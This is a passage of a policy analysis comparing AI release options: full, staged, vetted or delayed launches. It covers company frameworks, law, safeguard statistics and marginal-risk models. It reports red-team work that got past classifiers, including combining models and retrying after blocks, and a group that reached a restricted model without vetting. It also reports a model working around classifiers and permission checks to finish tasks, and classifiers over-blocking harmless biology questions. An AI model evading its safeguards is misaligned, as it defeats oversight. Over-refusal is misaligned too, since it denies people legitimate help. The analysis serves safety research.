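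Anthropic's argument is strongest against halting training, because the company could lose its place at the frontier. It is weaker against a limited launch, because a company that sells a model only to vetted customers still earns some money from it and can still study the model and build the next one. It is weaker still against comparing launches, which takes staff time but does not oblige the company to fall behind. The old policy did not require a comparison either. It would have stopped a launch without adequate safeguards, but it did not require Anthropic to choose the safer of two acceptable launches.

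### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek, which is known for models that anyone can download, published a summary of its policy on systemic risks on the evening of 3 December 2026. The Chinese news outlet 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document was gone from the company's website by the next day. Users had saved copies, and press reports give the main terms.

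The policy treats publishing the weights and offering the model through a website or API as separate decisions. Approval for hosted access does not authorise a download, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must test the model without the hosted service's filters, because people who download the model will not have them.

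Reviewers assign the model one of three levels for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

| Level | Model's ability in that field | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Compare the risk with a "red line" and obtain approval |
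| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show, and record internally, an adequate safety margin below the red line |

A model can reach L3 in one field even if it is unremarkable overall. At L2, DeepSeek must apply strict mitigations and consider a staged release, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. 刘 adds that an ethics committee of at least seven people from management, safety, legal, product and other teams must approve the release of weights at L2 or above. 凤凰网科技 reports in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can suspend the release, substitute another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability.

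The red lines follow a framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two Chinese research organisations. The framework defines risk by the setting in which people will use the model, the source of the threat, and the abilities that enable the harm. This definition works better than a capability score for comparing launches, because the setting changes when a company hosts a model instead of publishing it. But DeepSeek acknowledges that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

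DeepSeek writes, in a passage that Exame quotes, that the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it. None of the American frameworks above presents the decision so directly as a choice. The instruction to consider a staged release is also unusual because it applies before anyone has found the full release unacceptable.

Even so, the policy mostly tests each channel on its own, and a model at L1 can pass both tests without anyone comparing the two channels. A DeepSeek model can also drop from L2 to L1 if a rival publishes stronger weights, without becoming any less dangerous. Because the company records the safety margin internally, outsiders can't check whether it is adequate.

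### How assessors scored the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria, which its assessors adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations from the policy, their reasoning, and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

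According to the paper, a company that cannot reach its required level of protection should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can. The paper discusses this commitment under risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17%. Combining the best practices would raise the score to only 39%, the lowest combined score among the assessment's four parts.

Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing, and it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Every company also scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and without a stated tolerance, an outsider cannot tell when a pause is due.

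These scores measure written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. The assessors checked whether a commitment existed more than how good it was, and they acknowledge that their scoring was partly subjective. Low scores are unsurprising because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. The paper dates from 2025, so Anthropic's leading score is for a policy that still contained the old pause commitment.

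### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show they comply by signing the EU's 2025 Code of Practice. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

Measure 4.2 of the Code allows a signatory to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must act before going further. It can keep the model off the market, restrict access, withdraw or recall the model, or add safeguards, and must then reassess the risks. Elsewhere, the Code suggests opening access in stages, for example by starting with vetted users or withholding the weights at first. The signatory must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that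 finding would no longer hold, but it does not have to report which other release options it considered.

The Code contains most of the alternatives to full release. It is stricter than Anthropic's policy in one respect, because the duty to hold back a model doesn't depend on what competitors do. But that duty applies only if a company judges its own launch unacceptable. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, although the Act still applies to the company.

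California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it may also encourage them to make vaguer ones. California could hold a company to a promise to compare three launch plans before each release, but the law does not require companies to make such a promise.

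New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard might have indirectly made alternatives to full release legally relevant, because American courts often judge whether a product's risk was unreasonable by asking whether the maker could have used a reasonable, safer design. Later amendments dropped the ban and left a law close to California's, requiring developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents.

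Federal policy is voluntary. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the administration in June to go beyond President Trump's executive order on AI and require testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The administration still had not published its voluntary testing framework in September, so outsiders could not tell whether it was asking companies to compare release options.

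In September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. These measures could improve the evidence in a review and make that evidence harder for executives to ignore. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own procedure won't flag the absence of alternatives to full release if the procedure didn't require the company to consider them.

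Anthropic has proposed a stronger role for government. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues for giving officials the power to "block or deter" a launch when the model carries a serious danger of catastrophe. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that developers test their models, show how they have reduced the risks, publish the findings, and answer to an agency with authority to act on them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and control of the overall pace.

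A public veto would take the final decision away from people who profit from the launch. But an agency that could only approve or block a launch would have the same weakness as a company's own go/no-go decision. To avoid that weakness, the agency would need to see alternatives to the proposed launch and be able to approve it on narrower terms.

### The duty to compare in environmental law

American environmental law has required this kind of comparison since 1970. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must study the effects of any major action that would significantly affect the environment, whether the action is its own project or a private one that needs federal approval. The agency must examine "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are feasible and meet the project's purpose, as well as the effects of taking no action.

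The agency first defines the purpose and chooses the alternatives. It then estimates the effects of each, usually publishes a draft for comment, answers the comments, and explains its decision. Opponents can sue if it leaves out a reasonable alternative. The equivalent for an AI launch would be a published comparison of full release, release to vetted users, delayed release and no release. The company would prepare it before deciding, even if full release looked acceptable.

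Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency that has properly studied the alternatives may still choose the most harmful option. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a 1989 Supreme Court case, concerned a proposed ski resort in Washington State. The Forest Service had compared five levels of development, from no resort to one for 10,500 skiers at a time, and approved a large one. The Court upheld the decision, explaining that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

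An agency can also influence the result of a review by how it defines the project's purpose. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), a federal appeals court considered the expansion of Toledo's airport for a cargo company. The aviation agency had studied only two options in detail, approving the expansion and doing nothing. The court accepted this but warned that agencies may not define their goals so narrowly that only one option can meet them. An AI company could similarly define the purpose of a launch as giving every subscriber its best model, which would rule out vetted access from the start. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how they conduct these reviews, which makes a short list of alternatives harder to challenge.

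Still, the agency has to state the options publicly and give reasons, so critics can point to any it ignored. No AI framework or law described above gives outsiders that opportunity. The environmental statute doesn't either, because it binds federal agencies and an AI company needs no federal permit to launch a model.

Environmental reviews are also slow. In 2023 Congress generally limited full statements to two years and 150 pages, but two years would still be far too long for companies that launch new models every few months. A comparison of four or five launch plans could be much shorter, since much of the testing would apply to all of them.

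## Testing each option

Reviewers cannot use a capability score to rank release options that share the same model, because a company releases a whole system: the model, the safeguards around it, the tools it can use and the people who have access. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's abilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools it has and what other systems it connects to.

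Even a change to the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message) can affect how often a model responds harmlessly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results for the same model tested on harmful prompts with and without a system prompt. Its answers were harmless 94.67% of the time without one and 99.53% of the time with the one Anthropic uses on its Claude.ai website, a drop in the failure rate from about 5.3% to 0.5%.

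To compare release options, reviewers need to know what the model can do without safeguards and with the safeguards proposed for each option. They also need to know the misuse classifier's error rates, how reliable any user vetting is, and how capable the weaker model is if one takes over when the classifier blocks a request.

### One model in two versions

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted partners, has its safeguards on cybersecurity and biology lifted. Fable 5, for the public, has the same weights and extra classifiers. When these flag a request, most of Anthropic's products pass it to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair includes these results:

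| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, the substitute | Fable 5, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a working exploit for Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% | Not reported |
| Finds a flaw in open-source software and can use it to overwrite memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | Not reported |
| Reproduces a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | Not reported |
| Answers harmful prompts harmlessly | 97.09% | 97.46% | 96.94% |
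| Refuses harmless prompts on sensitive subjects | 0.03% | 0.35% | 0.01% |

In the Firefox test, Anthropic gave each model a set of known crashes in an old version of the browser and asked it to turn one into a working attack. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials. Handing such a task to Opus 4.8 instead removes about nine-tenths of that ability, but it gives much less protection against reproducing known flaws, which Opus 4.8 does nearly as well as Mythos 5. The scores on harmful prompts differ by less than a percentage point across the three columns, so a reviewer who saw only those scores would think the versions equally safe.

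Anthropic inferred Fable 5's abilities in cybersecurity instead of reporting them. Its classifiers fired consistently in these tests, so it concluded that Fable 5 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A rough calculation supports this. If the classifier misses a share *m* of attacks, the full model succeeds at a rate *a*, and the substitute succeeds at a rate *b*, then an attacker's chance of success is:

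m × a + (1 − m) × b

In a separate test of exploit writing, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, so *m* is about 0.7%. With the Firefox figures for *a* and *b*, the chance of success is about 9.4%, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8 alone. This estimate combines results from different tests and leaves out any safeguards on Opus 4.8 itself. Nearly all of the 9.4% comes from the substitute, so using a weaker substitute would reduce it far more than improving the classifier. If attackers learned to evade the classifier half the time, their chance of success would rise to about 49%.

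A review should therefore test the choice of substitute separately. Fable 5.1 also falls back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's newer model, Opus 5, would have given customers better answers, but it wrote working exploits in 52.4% of the Firefox trials.

The result also depends on the baseline. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the practical alternative to Fable 5 was Opus 4.8 for every request, not Mythos 5 for everyone. Compared with Opus 4.8, Fable 5 adds about 0.6 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, if the classifier performs as it did in the test.

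OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares access tiers by the share of advanced cybersecurity requests the model completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% with its public safeguards and 2.0% on the Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further for the Red tier, completed 95.0%. The Blue tier made little difference on this measure because it removes the blocks around the model but not the refusals that OpenAI trained into it.

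These percentages measure each version's willingness to respond, not its ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into full attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at the standard length. Someone who got past Sol's refusals would have had a very capable attack tool, so a reviewer can't treat a 2% completion rate as evidence that the ability is gone.

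### What the classifier misses and what it blocks

A stricter classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more legitimate ones. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post for Fable 5 that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts in Anthropic's own test. According to Natural20's *Mythos 5 just got released*, Anthropic says that fewer than 5% of sessions fall back to the weaker model. An outside tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless academic questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 (36%). It blocked every question in high-school biology and none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

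All three figures could be right. If Opus 4.8 answers a flagged question, Anthropic's test probably doesn't count that as a refusal. The 5% covers every kind of session, most of which don't involve biology, and it includes requests that the classifier was right to flag. The outside test was small and drew heavily on the affected subjects. A biology teacher and an accountant will therefore have very different experiences with the product, and an average over all customers won't reflect either person's experience.

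The share of requests that are harmful also affects how many of a classifier's blocks are mistakes. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that errs 1% of the time on both harmful and legitimate requests would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocked would be legitimate. It would probably block a larger share of legitimate requests from vetted security firms, because their work looks like an attack much more often.

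These rates can change after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. To judge such an update, reviewers also need the new miss rate, because a classifier that blocks less overall will also block fewer legitimate requests. In September Anthropic reported on both kinds of error for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale for catching harmful examples, and they blocked fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's had, though still more than Opus 5's.

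A miss rate should also come with a description of the attacker. The 407 flagged sessions involved no determined attempt at evasion, and the flag came after 27 turns on average, when the model had already done some work. Anthropic ran a tougher test in which an automated attacker could go back and try again after each block. The attacker completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

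Human specialists got further on some tasks. Within hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way to get answers to single harmful questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attempts by top experts. This claim is more informative than a percentage alone because it includes the effort needed to get past the classifiers.

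Attackers can also use other models. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never obtained a complete exploit from it alone. In four sessions, the testers obtained one by combining its answers with work from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce similar results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. But if the testers had been allowed only one model, they would not have found these exploits, and reviewers would have had no reason to ask how much Fable 5.1 contributed to them.

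### Whether vetting works

User vetting can admit dishonest applicants and exclude honest ones. It can also fail after approval, when a user goes beyond the agreed work or a thief takes over the account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes stolen accounts and unapproved uses among the dangers its safeguards have to address.

According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), members of a Discord group reached a restricted Anthropic model without passing any checks. They reportedly guessed its web address, helped by the company's naming conventions and a contractor's access. If the account is accurate, even perfect screening of applicants would not have stopped them.

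Companies publish much less about these failures than about classifier errors. OpenAI's August announcement describes its checks on users but gives no error rates for them. A company could estimate such rates by rechecking a random sample of approvals using independent evidence, submitting controlled test applications with false credentials, and running drills to see how quickly staff notice a stolen account. It could also review a sample of rejections to find out how many honest defenders it shuts out.

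The consequences of a vetting failure depend on what the approved version can do. A thief who takes over a Mythos 5 account gets the model that wrote working Firefox exploits in 88.4% of trials, while a stolen Fable 5 account provides only what a new customer could get by signing up.

### A safety case for fifty organisations

The claims in a safety case may stop being true when access widens. Suppose a company offers a model with few restrictions to 50 vetted organisations, each with ten users, and one user in 10,000 would misuse it in a given year. The chance that none of the 500 users misuses it that year is about 95%, so the company can reasonably base its safety case on the claim that misuse is unlikely. Its staff can also investigate any suspicious session by phoning the organisation.

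If the company then offers the model to 10 million people, the same rate would mean 1,000 misusers a year. The real rate would probably be higher, because nobody has vetted these users. The company can no longer claim that misuse is unlikely, and it can't phone every user. It has to show that people who try to misuse the model won't get dangerous help, which requires evidence about classifiers and refusals rather than vetting.

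A good safety case for the public version does not cover the version for vetted users, because it depends on blocks that the company removes for those users. A release to fewer people can therefore need stronger evidence on some points, such as account theft.

Anthropic had to extend its own analysis when it widened access. Its earlier risk assessment of Mythos Preview, a restricted model, had not covered two ways a misaligned model could cause harm outside the company: undermining research at other AI developers and distorting decisions in major governments. Anthropic considered both once the public could use Fable 5. It rated monitoring as only a weak protection in both cases, because Anthropic can see much less of what a model does for customers than of what it does inside the company.

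Anthropic still judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low. It had found no sign that the model had consistent goals of the relevant kind, and the already public Opus 4.8 raised the same two concerns.

### What a limited release can teach

Limited releases are a good way to expose common problems. OpenAI let its own staff use Astra before offering it to customers, at first under tight restrictions, and based its monitoring of customers' use on the system it had run internally. Security researchers who used an earlier cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complained of persistent refusals. That model completed 57.3% of advanced requests, and OpenAI trained its successor to complete 95.0%. Real use also avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested.

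Rare problems take far more observation to find. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. A trial with a few hundred sessions would probably have missed these cases.

The "rule of three" gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a trial with no incidents. If each session independently has a probability *p* of a serious incident, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

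(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After a trial of 10,000 sessions without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If the company then widens access and users run 100 million sessions, the number of serious incidents could be anywhere from zero to about 30,000.

The company would need 30 million sessions without an incident to rule out more than ten incidents in 100 million sessions. By then it would have run almost a third of the full release as a trial. A limited release can't supply the main evidence about the rarest and worst harms, so reviewers have to rely on tests of the model's abilities and safeguards.

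Real trials usually prove less than the formula suggests. If monitoring catches only half of the incidents, the possible total doubles to 60,000. Sessions from the same organisation also resemble one another because they involve the same staff, tasks and security controls. In the extreme case where every session in an organisation turns out the same way, 10,000 sessions from 50 organisations amount to only 50 observations, and the limit is about 6% of organisations.

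A larger problem is that the company chose vetted users because they seemed unlikely to attack anyone, so their clean record is almost no evidence of what criminals would do with the model. More sessions from the same people would not change that. OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card six days after launch, writing that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

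Paid testers can act as attackers, but the same statistical limit applies to their results. In June, Anthropic reported that all 2,000 attempts to get past Fable 5's safeguards in a private competition had failed. By the rule of three, up to 0.15% of attempts could still succeed. An attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

A public competition used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and succeeded twice, each time on only one task. The larger number of attempts makes this result more reassuring, but participants in both competitions lacked the direct programming access needed for highly automated attacks. They also could not go back a step after being blocked, as real attackers might.

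### Conditions for widening access

The value of a staged release depends on how the company decides whether to move to the next step. Anthropic explained the general release of Fable 5 by saying that its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". OpenAI announced that a group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. Neither statement gives a result that would have kept access narrow. If a company sets its conditions for widening access before the first step, it is harder for it to treat any outcome as a success afterward.

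A condition should define what counts as an incident and how staff will look for it. "No serious misuse" is too vague if nobody has decided whether a blocked attempt counts. Blocks on legitimate work should be measured separately for the groups most affected, such as biologists and security researchers. The condition should also specify the exact version under test. A new classifier, tool or system prompt can make earlier sessions poor evidence about later ones, so a major change should restart the count.

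The company can work out how many sessions to observe from the number of incidents it would tolerate at the next step, which depends on how it weighs harms against benefits. If it expects a million sessions at that step and would accept at most ten serious incidents, it needs 300,000 sessions without one to be 95% confident of staying within that limit. If one incident occurs, the same confidence requires about 474,000 sessions in total. The condition for moving to the next step should also set a minimum number of organisations, and it should require a fixed amount of work by independent testers because ordinary users don't test a model the way attackers would.

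The company should set a deadline for its decision and say what happens if the evidence is still incomplete by then. The safer default is to leave access as it is, so that a slow trial doesn't lead automatically to a launch. Repairs need deadlines too. Anthropic promises to "move quickly" if someone publishes a method that defeats most of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but with a fixed limit, such as 24 hours, staff would know when to withdraw the affected feature.

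A named person should be able to stop or reverse the step without waiting for a meeting, and that person shouldn't be responsible for the product's sales. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra pages staff who can stop a task while it is running. Similarly, one person can have the power to suspend a customer's access immediately, while a separate committee decides whether to restore it.

Stopping a limited release should require much less evidence than widening it. It takes hundreds of thousands of sessions without a serious incident to support a claim that such incidents are rare, but a single stolen account can show that the vetting has failed. The company should also rehearse the reversal by switching some users to the weaker model and checking that they can no longer use the restricted features.

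## Weighing one option against another

By testing each option, a company learns how often its safeguards fail and what an attacker can do when they fail. To choose between the options, the company also has to estimate what attackers would do without the release, what rivals will launch, and what defenders will do with any extra time.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a release and the baseline risk without it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain why developers find this easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare and leave little data, so nobody can estimate total risk reliably, but a tester can often tell whether a model makes an attack easier than before. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk and ask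 what these models add to the risks society already accepts from tools such as search engines.

How much risk a model appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. A company can compare its model with human experts, its own last model, the tools of some past year, or a rival's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use. If five companies in turn each release a model that raises attackers' success rate by one percentage point, each model is one point above the post-AI baseline at its release, but the fifth is five points above the pre-AI baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025)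 describes a fixed historical standard as the alternative to marginal risk. A fixed standard would catch this cumulative increase.

By October 2025, at least six developers' safety frameworks referred to rivals' models in this way, some only implicitly. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it promises to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

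Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can make that judgement well. It would have to know how capable and how well protected the rival's model is, and rivals don't publish enough to show either. Some harms, such as damage to users' mental health, also grow with the number of people using a poorly protected model, whoever makes it. Two models can also do more harm together than either could alone, as Trajectory Labs found when it combined Fable 5.1 with a weaker model.

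European transport regulators also use a relative standard, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI developers have no shared baseline. Williams and colleagues add that no aviation company could expect a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The baseline matters much less when a company compares its own options. Let H₀ be the expected harm without a release, and H_A and H_B the expected harm under two launch plans. The difference between their marginal risks is:

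(H_A − H₀) − (H_B − H₀) = H_A − H_B

If a company measures two release options against the same baseline, the baseline cancels out when they are compared. A shared baseline that makes the added risk look small can get a dangerous launch past a fixed limit, but it can't make that launch look safer than a narrower one. This is a good reason to require a comparison as well as a limit.

### A thousand attacks in twelve weeks

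The following example is invented. Criminals make 1,000 attempts to break into computer systems, spread evenly over 12 weeks, and a new model would raise their success rate by 2 percentage points. The company considers three launches:

| Launch | Calculation | Successful attacks added |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1,000 × 2% | 20 |
| Public release with a classifier that stops 90% of misuse | 20 × 10% | 2 |
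| Vetted access that leaks to 1% of attempts | 20 × 1% | 0.2 |

Vetted access looks a hundred times safer than full release, but the table leaves out every benefit. It also holds the number of attempts fixed at 1,000. Suppose attackers succeed 5% of the time without the model and 7% with it. If easy public access leads people who would not otherwise have tried to make 500 more attempts, those attempts add 35 successful attacks, more than the 20 in the table.

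The figure for the classifier depends on attackers giving up once it blocks them. If each attacker could try three times, with the same independent chance of getting through each time, 27% would get past it, and the release would add 5.4 attacks instead of 2. The figure for vetted access depends on a leaked account giving the same help as a public one. Vetted users often get a version with fewer refusals, so suppose it raises an attempt's chance of success by 20 percentage points instead of 2. The ten attempts that use it would then add two attacks, as many as with the classifier when attackers try only once.

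Now suppose that a rival releases an equally capable model, without a classifier, at the end of week 4. An immediate full release then adds only 6.7 attacks, all in the first four weeks, because criminals could use the rival's model after that. If the company delays its release by four weeks, the release adds none. About 13.3 attacks follow the rival's release either way, but that number falls to 6.7 if defenders use the four-week delay to halve the advantage that the models give attackers.

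| Plan | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release, defenders do nothing | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20 |
| Four-week delay, defenders do nothing | 0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Immediate release, defenders halve the advantage by week 5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Four-week delay, defenders get the model and halve the advantage by week 5 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Defenders also get the model in an immediate release (third row). If they use it equally well, the delay prevents 6.7 attacks rather than 13.3, and the defenders' work prevents the other 6.7. A delay in which nobody outside the company has the model therefore does no better than releasing it to everyone at once and letting defenders get started.

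The attacks after week 4 also don't count against either company. If both launched on the same day, each could truthfully claim that its release added nothing, because criminals would have had the other model anyway, yet there would still be 20 more successful attacks. A reviewer who looks only at marginal risk would miss these attacks and any chance to reduce them by helping defenders or agreeing with the rival on a later launch date.

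### Waiting when a release cannot be undone

A company has less reason to delay a decision it can reverse. If it can't reverse the decision, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists study as "real options". *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about firms adopting AI, summarises the standard result that a firm facing an irreversible investment and an uncertain payoff should generally require more than a positive expected return before it commits.

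Suppose publishing a model's weights has a 90% chance of doing good worth 10 units and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 60 through an undiscovered danger. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. But if a month of testing would reveal any danger, and the delay loses 1 unit of benefit, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

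More generally, waiting pays when

p × q × L > c

where *p* is the chance of a serious hidden danger, *q* is the chance that the wait reveals it if it exists, *L* is the loss avoided and *c* is the cost of waiting. For a hosted model, *L* is smaller, because the company can withdraw the model when trouble appears. If it could do so after losing only 5 units, releasing immediately would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, slightly more than waiting. The same uncertainty can therefore justify a hosted launch now and a delay in publishing the weights.

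Delaying a release has option value only if the company learns something from the wait and could act on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that a decision made in stages is a real option only if there is a credible right to choose later, a limited downside, and a meaningful decision still to make. A company that announces a launch date and will keep to it whatever its tests show gets only the drawbacks of waiting.

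Some dangers will not show up during the wait. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it had to learn from real use. A small hosted trial can reveal more than another month of internal testing while keeping the weights private. Even then, *q* stays well below 1 for downloadable models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that comparing a model with other tools on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, because people can later fine-tune the model in ways that weaken its protections.

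Delay also carries risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses to do safety research, and counts both the later hazard that the research removes and the hazard that continues during the pause. If research is equally productive at any time and its results stay useful, pausing early is best because the results protect more of the development that follows. A later pause can be better if stronger models speed up safety research or if old results stop applying to new models. The paper concerns development rather than release, but a company delaying a launch also has to consider whether the work it plans to do will still be useful at launch.

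Lost benefits can be the largest cost. For the hypothetical model that finds software flaws, each month of delay would give up $100 million of benefit to avoid $9 million of harm. To break even, each month of delay would also have to prevent at least $91 million of later harm. Giving vetted defenders early access would lower that figure.

### How long a head start should last

Two papers from 2026 try to work out when the benefits of giving defenders a head start outweigh the drawbacks. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release as a three-player game. The developer moves first and chooses a window of *W* weeks in which defenders have the new model and attackers have only the previous generation. A window of zero is a public release, and an embargo keeps the new model from both sides for the game's full 48 weeks.

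The defender and the attacker then race over one or more software flaws. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has only to find the flaw and build an exploit, or can work backwards from a shipped patch. Each step succeeds in a given week with a probability that depends on the player's model. If a step has a weekly success rate κ, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, so the average time for a whole sequence is the sum of these:

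expected weeks = 1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + …

The paper's rates for two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and the stronger Mythos Preview, give the following averages for a single flaw:

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks to ship a patch | Weeks to build an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

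When both sides upgrade, both get faster, but the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to about 3. When only the defender upgrades, the patch comes first on average. These times leave out the attacker's option of studying a patch. Once an exploit works, the attacker does one unit of damage per week, reduced by the share of users who have installed the patch.

The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus the cost of delay:

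U(W) = u(W) − c × W

Here *u* is the negative of the expected damage, minus a small penalty for each action the defender takes, and *c* is the cost of keeping the model private for a week. Landolt and colleagues solve the race for every possible window, assuming both sides play as well as they can, and select the window with the highest payoff, which is the developer's equilibrium choice.

As both sides' models improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22, while the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. Keeping the attacker one generation behind raised the defender's welfare to −9.47. For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best window was 24 weeks. It improved welfare by 3.48 units over a public release and cut the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

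The researchers drew 150 sets of success rates for each of four successive upgrades to test how much this result depends on their estimates. A head start of some length was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. The share was lowest for the modest step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and highest for the step to Mythos Preview.

That percentage is less reassuring than it sounds because the success rates behind it are estimates, not measurements. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.1, play five experts: a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona read the same benchmark results and system cards, then estimated how often a given model would complete each step in a week. GPT-5.1 was not one of the rated models. The 150 draws vary the estimates according to how much the five personas disagreed.

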